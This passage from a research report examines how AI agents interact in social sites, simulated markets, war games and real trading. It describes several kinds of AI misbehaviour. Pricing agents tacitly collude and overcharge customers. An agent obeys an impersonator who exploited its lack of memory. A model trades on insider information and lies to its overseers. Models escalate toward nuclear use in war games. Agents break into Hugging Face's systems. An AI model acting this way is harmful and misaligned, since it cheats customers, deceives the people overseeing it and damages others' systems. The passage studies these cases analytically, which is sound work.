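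Long chains from agent to agent therefore seem unlikely on a site like this. The greater danger comes from a single popular post that many agents read at once. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received almost 97% of all upvotes, and another in which 18.4% of posts contained language urging readers to act. Li cites a count that found prompt injections in 2.6% of content. *When Agents Talk* (2026) focuses on malicious behaviour, noting that earlier studies had mostly looked at broad trends. Counting harmful posts is not enough to measure spread, because an instruction spreads only if agents obey it and pass it on.

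A few accounts can also produce what looks like mass behaviour to anyone who counts comments without checking their origin. In Li's data, four accounts run by one operator wrote 32% of all comments, often less than a second apart. Their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened.

### How often such failures happen

Shapira and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate failure rates. One example is enough to prove that a system has a weakness. Most of the sixteen cases they describe are failures, but that share is not a failure rate, because the researchers chose the cases to show different problems and did not record every failed attempt.

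How long testers keep trying also affects what such a trial finds. Several researchers tried to impersonate Ash's owner and failed because Ash checked the account's permanent ID. One of them then changed the display name and opened a new private conversation, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempts, and Ash obeyed. If the trial had ended a few days earlier, Ash might have been wrongly recorded as resistant to impersonation.

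Estimating a rate requires many runs of the same situation, including the unsuccessful ones, and some idea of how often that situation comes up in real use. Kim and colleagues did repeated runs, but they tested ordinary mistakes on benchmark tasks, not planted instructions. Even a long series of refusals can be misleading, because an agent that gives in to 5% of attempts would still refuse 14 independent attempts in a row about half the time.

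## Simulated markets and crises run by AI agents

A simulation lets researchers run a feedback loop many times and change one part of it at a time. They can rewind a market to its tenth day, rewrite one seller's plan and see how prices change. Much of this work concerns sellers, for whom economists can calculate two benchmarks. The competitive price is the one at which no seller can earn more by changing only its own price, and the monopoly price maximizes the sellers' combined profit.

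### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The current line of work began when Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of how well each action has paid in each situation. Here a situation is a set of recent prices and an action is the next price. A program that charges price a in situation s, earns profit π and ends up in situation s′ updates one entry in its table:

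Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α sets how much the latest round counts, δ sets how much future profit counts, and the last term is the best entry for the new situation. Because each entry includes expected future profit, a program can learn to avoid a price cut that brings high profit now but poor profits later.

In the basic version, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly price and well above the competitive one. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. The effect was weaker but still substantial with three or four firms.

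The programs may charge high prices because they have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more, so high prices alone don't prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues point to earlier programs that could not punish a rival because they had no memory of past actions, yet restricted their output even more than programs with a memory. They therefore reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by punishing any seller that cuts its price.

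The demand formula shows why punishment matters. If both firms charge 1.92, each earns about 33.8 per round (with sales scaled up by 100). A firm that cuts its price to 1.70 earns about 40.8 in that round and leaves its rival with 22.2. If both then fall back to the competitive price, each earns about 22.3. The firm that cut its price gains 7 once but loses more than 11 in every round of punishment, so even one such round can make the cut unprofitable.

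Calvano and colleagues found this pattern in the programs' learned behavior. A price cut led to a limited period of lower prices, then a gradual return to the old level. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, though prices began to rise much earlier. A firm that changes its price once an hour would take more than 11 years to complete 100,000 rounds.

### Language models that set prices

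Language models don't need this long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents in the same two-firm market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received up to 100 rounds of data on past prices and its own sales and profits, along with plans and insights it had written for itself. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was an AI system, and it could communicate only through its prices.

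Each agent's prompt included the instruction to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". One version of the prompt also repeated that profit was important and warned against actions that undermine it. The other added that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales volume. Neither version mentioned collusion or retaliation.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. The profit-focused version produced clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues later repeated that version with GPT-5.2. They also told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make future punishment deter them less.

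| Two-firm market, last 50 of 300 rounds | Average price | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, also told to prefer earlier profits | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, profit-focused prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 |

GPT-5.2 captured about 43% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, less than GPT-4 did with the same prompt. The newer model still overcharged customers, but these results give no reason to think that better models always collude more.

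#### Whether the agents punish price cuts

Fish and colleagues tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up. They rewound their simulations to an early round, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and erased its insights. Across 3,024 trials, the agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. When the sentence was about undercutting the rival, the price was 0.038 lower. They erased the insights in both cases, so the opposite results are good evidence that the content of the plan mattered. But the effect was small, at about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

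Fish and colleagues also measured how each agent's price followed its rival's previous price. With the profit-focused prompt, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the next round, part of which carried over into later rounds. With the other prompt, the response was only about 0.2 cents. They call this consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme. But sellers in ordinary competition would also follow a rival's price cut in this market, because a seller's most profitable price falls when its rival charges less. The evidence of punishment is therefore weaker for language models than for the Q-learning programs.

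Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four firms for 200 rounds, using inexpensive models from four AI companies. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut a Claude or Gemini agent by at least a cent, the agent cut its own price in the next round only about one time in five. Some of those undercuts may have been too small to be worth punishing. Still, when all four firms used Claude, or all four used Gemini, they kept most of the monopoly profit with little sign of retaliation.

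Many of the agents may have coordinated before they could react to one another. Every Gemini agent opened at a price of 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, so far above the monopoly level that each firm earned less than half the competitive profit. This looks more like a correlated failure than the stable cooperative equilibrium the agents described. Copies of one model seem to have made the same opening mistake and then left it uncorrected.

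### Markets with a mixture of models

Sellers in a real market may well use different models. Lee measured collusion with an index where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Models running the four firms | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
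| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

GPT's score was negative because its prices usually drifted so high that many customers stopped buying, which hurt both GPT and its customers. A regulator who looked only at profits would mistake this for competition.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 on the index and single-model markets averaged 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one firm per model was much more competitive, but that result is only suggestive after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons. Using different models can protect against shared mistakes, but it may also make a market more collusive if one of the added models opens with high prices and others follow.

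The firm that raised prices also did not gain the most. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to settle at a slightly higher price than Claude or DeepSeek, which took more of the sales. Investigators who look for the firm that gained the most could therefore miss the one that raised prices.

### Dividing a market

Sellers can also avoid competition by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two firms chose how much of two products to make. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity. In the main version, one firm could make product A for 40 per unit and product B for 50, and the other had the reverse costs. Both firms ran on the same model, and the experimenters tested six models over 50 rounds.

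If the firms compete, each makes both products, each product sells for about 63.3, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only the product that costs it less to make and acts as a monopolist, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800. Customers then get about 67% of the benefit they would get under competition.

In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up with one product to itself, and customers got about 73% of the benefit they would have had under competition. Several other models also divided the products effectively, though fewer restricted output enough to harm customers.

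Firms normally specialise in what they make cheaply, so it is more telling that a firm gave up profit by staying out of a market. With its rival making 60 units, the firm could have earned another 200 in one round by making 20 units of the product it had abandoned, which would have cost the rival 600. Lin and colleagues report that firms never went back in, and infer that the firms feared retaliation.

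The researchers did not force a firm to re-enter and watch the response, so the motive remains a guess. The prompt also gave agents a strong hint by saying that producing very little or even none of a product might be justified. Rerunning the experiment without that sentence would help show to what extent the agents came up with the strategy themselves.

### Why high prices can be a shortcut

In all these markets, the agents were instructed to earn long-run profit. They can do this by keeping prices high or dividing the market, but that defeats the purpose of competition law, which is to make sellers compete for customers. The law forbids rival firms from agreeing to fix prices or divide a market, but it generally requires evidence of an agreement, and these agents never made one. Their shortcut gets around this ban without clearly breaking it, and their principals may not know that the agents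 have taken it.

Asking a model beforehand whether it will collude gives a seller little protection. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the answer was no. That may have been accurate about explicit agreements, but a seller could reasonably take it to cover prices as well.

The resulting loop can also be hard to notice. Unlike the runaway textbook prices on Amazon, collusive prices may stay steady for months, so an alarm based on sudden price movements would not go off.

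### How much depends on the set-up

Simple markets make collusion easier. A seller that watches only one rival can quickly learn how it responds. The simulations also leave out much that could disrupt a high price, such as new firms or large customers who bargain. Readers may also suspect that the prompt was chosen to produce the desired result.

Fish and colleagues answered part of this objection by making demand vary at random, giving one firm a better product and giving the two firms different prompts. Prices stayed above the competitive level in each case. With different prompts, the agent that considered undercutting more earned more than its rival, so firms may have a reason to stop using the most collusive prompts.

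In their auction experiment, one sentence in the prompt nearly eliminated apparent collusion between two agents. The agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both. When they were told that lower winning bids bring higher profits, each agent's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value. When they were told that higher bids win more often, they bid almost the full value and average profit fell to 0.6%.

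Lin and colleagues still found market division when they varied the randomness of GPT-4.1's answers, with five runs per setting, and in a run where the firms' costs differed by only 1 instead of 10. Both checks involved only two firms. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) later paired models from different companies in a similar market and found roughly as much collusion as with matching pairs. Lee's own markets had four firms but used the cheapest models available, with as little reasoning as possible, so the models' ranking may not hold for stronger versions.

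Some simplifications make collusion harder. Fish and colleagues let the models communicate only through prices, and mention an Andon Labs experiment in which models that had other channels used them to collude. The evidence is convincing that language models can keep prices high without being told to. It is much less useful for predicting how high prices would go in a particular industry, because prices in the experiments varied widely with the model and the prompt.

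### Trading and herding

Simulated trading raises a different concern, that agents will copy one another and push prices away from what assets are worth. Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in February 2025 that generative AI could cause herding and amplify market swings, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025).

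Experiments at the Federal Reserve found less herding than this warning might suggest. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models in place of people to repeat classic laboratory studies of investment decisions. The models relied mostly on their private information and followed market trends less than people had. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

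However, when the experimenters explicitly guided the models towards maximising profit, the models could be led to herd in situations where herding was the best choice for each of them.

For example, suppose each trader gets a private tip that is right 70% of the time about whether an asset will rise or fall, and both outcomes start out equally likely. The first two traders buy, which suggests that both got tips that it will rise. A third trader with a tip that it will fall should still put the chance of a rise at 70%, because that tip cancels out only one of the first two. If the price hasn't moved, that trader should buy too, and so should everyone after. When the asset is going to fall, there is a 9% chance that the first two tips are both wrong, and then everyone buys.

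Each trader in the example acts sensibly, but the group fails to use most of its information. This matters because firms are likely to give real trading agents a profit goal. Hansen and Lee's main result therefore does not rule out herding in general. In a discussion of the work, Liu noted that AI might have less human bias or might reproduce it, so the effect could be in either direction.

Hashemi and colleagues found that agents herded far more than people when recommending songs, the opposite of the main result from the trading experiments. This may be because the trading experiments gave each agent private evidence of an asset's value, whereas a song's popularity may seem like reasonable evidence that it is good. Even agents that ignore the crowd can all sell at once if their "private" information comes from the same data vendor, which is the shared-signal problem in Danielsson and Uthemann's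 model.

Traders can also gain without herding. Fish and colleagues cite work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which Q-learning programs allowed speculators to sustain profits above the competitive level. A language model can also break trading rules on its own. Danielsson and Uthemann describe an experiment in which a model was told to obey securities law and maximise profit. After receiving private information, it traded on it illegally and then lied to its overseers. Preventing this would require fixing the agent itself, whereas herding and collusion also depend on how agents respond to the market.

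### A market that rewards the fastest reply

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built for AI agents. Some agents looked for restaurants or contractors on behalf of customers, while others answered questions and made offers on behalf of businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

A purchase counted as useful only if it met all the customer's requirements. If a suitable meal was worth $30 to a customer, buying one for $12 produced a benefit of $18. Spending $12 at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating produced a loss of $12. Choosing well therefore meant comparing the details and prices of several offers.

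All the models had a severe bias towards the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A business with a mediocre product could therefore gain more by replying faster than by improving the product.

Customers also did worse when the agents got 100 search results instead of three. Their total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the list. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list brings in more unsuitable businesses, and that the agents accept their early offers too quickly.

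The bias gives businesses a reason to make their agents act faster, even if this leaves less time for human checks. If one business speeds up, its rivals must follow or lose sales. The experiment measured the reward for speed but didn't test whether businesses would race to speed up. Such a race is a plausible inference, because each business would be rewarded for speed even if none of them wanted a faster market.

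Better design might remove much of the problem. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the market gave them the three most suitable businesses at the start. An agent could also wait for several offers before paying. Bansal and colleagues say that the harm from longer lists may come partly from how they designed the simulation, and the models they tested are no longer the strongest available.

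Biases like this can also support collusion between different kinds of business. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which a platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the weaknesses of shopping agents. Customers lost out even though the platform and the sellers had no agreement.

### War games

Simulated wars more closely resemble the case of two states whose cyber agents provoke each other. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models control eight imaginary nations. All five models they tested, which are now several generations old, showed some escalation, often in hard-to-predict ways. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

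*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports similar exercises with newer models, including GPT-5.2. It places actions on a scale that ends at 1,000, a full strategic nuclear exchange. The use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for more limited strikes, begins at 450. Every model made nuclear threats or signals. Nuclear use was less common, though models were often willing to use tactical weapons to pursue their goals. Full nuclear war was rare. The models differed sharply in how far they escalated.

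In two of the cases that reached 1,000, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation, a final nuclear warning (950) in one and an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in the other. A random element in the simulation raised both to 1,000, so counting them as decisions to start a full nuclear war would exaggerate what the model chose. They still show the danger of acting close to a limit when events are not fully under control.

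The models sometimes became less aggressive, but they never made even a symbolic concession when they were losing, which is the most worrying result for feedback loops. *AI Arms and Influence* suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation. If both sides behave this way, they lose one of the main ways people have ended confrontations.

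The war game results may not predict what a model would do with real weapons, because a war game has no real casualties and a model may treat it as a contest to win. The random escalation also affects the results, and different rules might make compromise more attractive.

People also escalate in war games, so the results need a human comparison. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that human experts and language models behaved differently, but they used older models and a different game. If human teams played the 2026 scenarios under the same rules, researchers could see whether the refusal to concede came from the models or from the game.

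## What trading and pricing algorithms have done in real markets

Financial markets have the longest record of automated systems reacting to one another. Almost all of these systems were simple programs with fixed rules, not agents built on language models, so the record is much better evidence about feedback loops than about how today's agents would behave.

### The flash crash, minute by minute

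On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then recovered almost all of the loss in the next fifteen minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) notes that no economic news could explain the swing.

The main official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and securities. It begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to protect the shares it held against a fall in the market. The company set out to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

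| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling in a market that is already nervous and thin. Fast trading firms and other buyers absorb the first sales. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. In the same minutes they trade nearly 140,000. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders pass contracts rapidly among themselves. They trade over 27,000 but add only about 200 to their holdings. |
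| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange automatically pauses trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini's price steadies and then climbs. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 separate shares and funds, over 20,000 trades go through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to where it started. |

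The E-mini fell 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the pause and rose 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it. A separate crisis in individual shares lasted longer than the one in futures. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, and so many stopped at once that there were almost no buyers for some sell orders.

### Where the loop lay

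The selling program used trading volume to estimate how much the market could absorb. Heavy trading usually means there are many willing buyers, but on 6 May volume rose sharply while buyers withdrew.

In the fourteen seconds before the pause, fast traders accounted for 27,000 contracts of trading but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, that volume allowed the program to sell roughly 2,400 more contracts. More selling gave the fast traders more contracts to trade with each other, which raised volume again.

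The strength of this loop depended on how much trading each sale set off. If each contract the program sold led to m contracts of trading in the next minute, the loop gain was 0.09 × m, so the selling could sustain itself only if m was above 11. The published totals aren't enough to calculate m, because much of the volume came from people who would have been trading anyway. But the high volume clearly sped up the program, which finished in about 19 minutes while trading ran at nearly eight times its pace earlier in the day. At that earlier pace, the same rule would have spread the sale over roughly two and a half hours.

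However, the loop can't be the whole explanation. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the exchange paused trading. It sold the other 40,000 by 2:51, at nearly three times the earlier rate, while prices rose. The same rule could therefore accompany a crash or a recovery, depending on whether there were enough buyers.

The order was enormous compared with the amount that short-term traders were willing to hold. The seller, Waddell & Reed, defended itself by pointing out that it accounted for about 1% of the day's volume, as reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. That comparison is less useful because most of the volume came from traders who bought and sold in nearly equal amounts, whereas this order was only to sell.

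### Five seconds without trading

The exchange's pause was an automatic circuit breaker, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues describe in *The Flash Crash* (*Journal of Finance*). Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Executing one can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If a chain of stop orders would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points, the exchange stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price.

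The five-second pause was too short for people to work out what was wrong and agree on a response, but long enough for trading programs to submit new buy orders. It interrupted the loop by stopping trading and gathering the available orders into one auction, so nobody could gain by selling a moment before everyone else.

CME Group, which runs the exchange, credits the pause with helping the recovery. The E-mini and the shares behind it fell almost in step until the pause. Then the E-mini stopped falling, while the stock market, which had no such mechanism, kept going down. The timing supports CME's claim, and this is the closest thing to a controlled test from that day. But the comparison is between two different markets, CME has an interest in the answer, and buyers might have returned at that price without a pause. US exchanges later introduced pauses for individual shares, which had their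 own side effects.

### Were the fast traders to blame?

Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of every completed E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. The data did not include labels for fast trading firms, so the researchers inferred which accounts belonged to them from trading behaviour. Among accounts that bought and sold all day while holding very little at any one time, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders.

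These 16 accounts were involved in about a third of trading on the earlier days and 29% on 6 May. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. They and the slower short-term traders combined held under 6,000. In the minutes before the pause, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors would buy. Most of the excess went to traders who probably bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which would have carried the fall into the stock market.

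The fast traders also often traded just before a price changed. On the three ordinary days, they made about 34% of the purchases in which a buyer accepted a seller's posted price. Their share was 58% for the last 100 contracts before the price rose and 15% for the first 100 after. So they tended to buy the last contracts at the old price, leaving slower traders to pay the new one. Their behaviour on 6 May was similar.

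In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. On a calm day, their way of trading speeds up small price changes in both directions, which mostly cancel out. When nearly everyone is selling, it makes prices fall faster. The final article is more cautious about cause and effect because prices and traders' holdings affect each other. Its main finding is that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell.

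That finding matters for detecting dangerous agents in advance. The fast traders' behaviour looked harmless from Monday to Wednesday, and the same behaviour helped to deepen a crash on Thursday. A supervisor watching for a switch to new and reckless behaviour would have had no switch to detect.

The analysis has a large gap because it covers only completed trades. It cannot show who withdrew their buy orders or why these orders became so scarce, and it cannot test explanations in which the important orders never led to a trade.

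### The trader near Heathrow

That explanation came in April 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home on the edge of London. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) accuses him of using an automated system for spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them.

According to the criminal complaint reprinted in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, Sarao's layered orders made up between 20% and 29% of all displayed E-mini sell orders for over two hours on 6 May, until about 2:40 p.m. in New York. The price fell by 3.6% in that time. He also placed 135 other large sell orders, totalling 32,046 contracts, and cancelled 132 of them. A program that relied on the displayed orders would have greatly overestimated the real selling interest.

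Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not establish how much he had to do with the crash. When it announced its charges, the CFTC (2015) alleged only that he contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues judged it "highly unlikely" that his orders, even if illegal, could have caused it, and instead blamed the state of the market combined with the large sale. One of them, Joseph Grundfest, was a former SEC commissioner (Fortune, 2016).

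The timing and long history of the scheme both suggest that Sarao's spoofing played a limited role in the crash. His layering ended at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. The CFTC also accused him of similar manipulation over several years, but the market did not collapse in this way on the other days he traded. Spoofing may help explain why the market was so lopsided by early afternoon, but not why prices collapsed when they did or why they recovered within minutes.

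Sarao's case still shows how deliberately false orders can contribute to a feedback loop among trading programs. His orders worked by changing what other traders' programs did, so he had more influence over programs that relied more on displayed orders.

### A market in many pieces

The E-mini trades on a single exchange, but a US share may trade on a dozen or more. If these exchanges have different rules for slowing trading, one can stop while the others continue, and orders move to them. In its response to the official report, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require the same price limits everywhere and a brief pause like its own.

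Kirilenko and colleagues mention two studies that support this view. Madhavan found that the exchange-traded funds (baskets of investments that trade like shares) whose prices fell to absurd levels tended to be those with especially scattered trading. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the E-mini and the largest fund tracking the same index may have broken down during the crash. Traders normally keep the two prices together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. If they stop, a seller in one market can no longer reach the buyers in the other.

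Fragmentation best explains the wild prices of individual shares after 2:45, when futures were already recovering. It explains the beginning less well, because the initial fall was in a futures contract that traded on only one exchange. Fragmentation could explain that fall only if the link between markets had failed early enough.

The explanations mostly concern different parts of the afternoon, so more than one can be right. The large sale is the most convincing trigger. The 9% rule and the fast traders passing contracts to one another can explain why the selling accelerated, and the splitting of stock trading across many venues can explain why the damage spread so unevenly. None of this shows that removing any one element would have prevented the crash.

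### Thousands of much smaller crashes

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) looked for brief crashes and spikes in US share prices from 2006 to early 2011. They counted an event if a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, or roughly 14 per trading day across the whole market.

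The shortest events differed statistically from the longer ones. Johnson and colleagues placed the transition somewhere below one second, close to the time a person needs to recognise a danger and react. They interpreted it as a shift from a market where people and machines trade together to one where only machines can trade. In their model, large price moves occur when many programs share a few strategies and make the same trade at once.

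Price records alone can't establish that this crowding took place. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) had already proposed a simpler cause. US rules let a trader send an intermarket sweep order, which an exchange can fill immediately without checking for better prices elsewhere. A large one can use up all the buy orders at the best price, then those at each lower price in turn. One impatient trader can therefore cause a rapid series of falls when there are few buy orders, without any feedback loop.

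Later work also gives mixed evidence on whether fast traders cause these jumps. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found that high-frequency traders on the Nasdaq exchange usually traded against an extreme move in a single share, buying as others sold. When several shares moved sharply at once, their net trading added to the pressure. This evidence, which comes from real trading instead of a model, is consistent with the idea that the same agents can calm small disturbances and amplify large ones.

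The count from Johnson and colleagues is therefore good evidence that prices often move too fast for anyone to intervene, but it doesn't reliably show how often interaction between programs is the cause. Most of the events ended on their own, usually before a person could have noticed them.

### Knight Capital, a fast failure without a loop

A rapid loss is not in itself evidence that algorithms interacted. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in its own software.

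According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent out customers' orders. The new code reused a switch that, on the eighth server, still activated a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function split each customer order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once these had filled it. But years earlier Knight had moved the code that kept track of how much had been filled, so the function never received the signal to stop. The server turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

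Other traders took the opposite side of those trades, and some share prices moved sharply. But the failure did not come from interaction, because the faulty server would have kept sending orders even in a simulated market with no other traders. Fixing it was also entirely up to Knight.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these messages as alarms and nobody acted on them. Once trading had begun, staff were slow to respond because they first had to understand the fault, and they based their first attempt at a repair on the wrong diagnosis. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to activate the old function as well and increased the losses.

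### Petrol stations that slowly raised their margins

The best-known evidence of slower harm from pricing algorithms comes from German petrol stations. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to the German competition authority, so the data are unusually complete. Automatic pricing software became widely available to them in 2017.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied how the software affected prices. No public list showed which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in pricing behaviour. A station that starts using such software is likely to change its price more often, make smaller changes and respond faster to nearby rivals. They classed a station as an adopter if several of these measures shifted at about the same time. Many of the shifts happened around when the software became widely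 available.

Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't. For example, an owner who expects a profitable year may be more willing to invest. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt, since a decision at headquarters is less likely to depend on local conditions.

| Local market | Change in profit margin after adoption |
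|---|---|
| One station with no nearby rival | No significant change |
| All stations that had rivals, on average | Up 9% |
| Two rival stations, one adopts | No significant change |
| Two rival stations, both adopt | Up 28% |

A 28% increase on a margin of 8 cents a litre is a little over 2 cents. That is small for one driver but large for the station, and the driver has no practical way to tell why the price is higher.

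In the table, margins rose only where both rivals adopted the software, which suggests that the programs' responses to each other caused the increase. If the software had just helped stations judge what customers would pay, stations without rivals should have gained too. Margins should also have risen when only one of two rivals adopted it, if one program were enough. The increase took about a year to emerge, which fits the slow learning of the programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, though those programs would have needed many years in a real market.

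The study doesn't show what the programs learned. They may have learned that rivals quickly retaliate against a price cut, or they may just have stopped trying cuts that were no longer profitable. Two rivals may also have bought their software from the same supplier, which would then be part of the explanation. Adoption was inferred, so some stations are probably in the wrong group. Random errors of this kind would tend to shrink the measured difference between the groups, so they are unlikely to have created one this large.

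The authorities had every price within minutes and could have examined them for months, but slightly higher margins over a year look much like the effect of slightly weaker competition.

### Language-model agents in live trading

Financial firms widely use language models for research and office work, but far fewer let them act without supervision. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 75% of firms said they used some form of AI, but only 2% of the uses they listed involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey is two years old and covers the whole financial industry, so it probably understates what trading firms do now.

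The best-known public trial was Alpha Arena, which the start-up Nof1 ran in October and November 2025. Six leading language models each received $10,000 of real money and the same market data, and traded cryptocurrency derivatives without a human approving their trades. Four of the six lost money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22%, and GPT-5 lost more than 60%. One run of a few weeks is too short to separate skill from luck, and the accounts were too small to move the market. The trial did show that firms can connect language models directly to a live exchange, and that the models may take large risks there.

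These agents needed seconds or minutes to make a decision, whereas high-frequency programs act in thousandths of a second, so the agents are unlikely to take over the rapid passing of contracts seen in 2010. They could more easily replace the mutual fund company, deciding how much to sell and choosing the rule a faster program follows to sell it. If many firms' agents ran on the same model and made that choice at the same time, their combined orders could be much larger than the company's 75,000 contracts.

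No major official investigation published by the end of 2025 traced a market-wide price swing to language-model agents. This is only mildly reassuring, because trading records identify accounts, not the kind of software behind them. Kirilenko and colleagues therefore had to infer who the fast traders were, and Assad and colleagues similarly had to guess which stations had bought pricing software. A language model that only advises a human trader, or sets the limits for an older program, would be even harder to detect. Unless firms record which orders began with an agent, investigators could examine every trade in a future crash and still miss the agents' role.

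## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of its kind. Four days after the announcement, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had carried out the attack.

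Two detailed accounts of the attack came out on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of the three work at METR, which measures what AI models can do, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. Their account of the agents' beliefs and motives rests on that reasoning, which may not fully explain why a model acts as it does.

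### A test with impossible tasks

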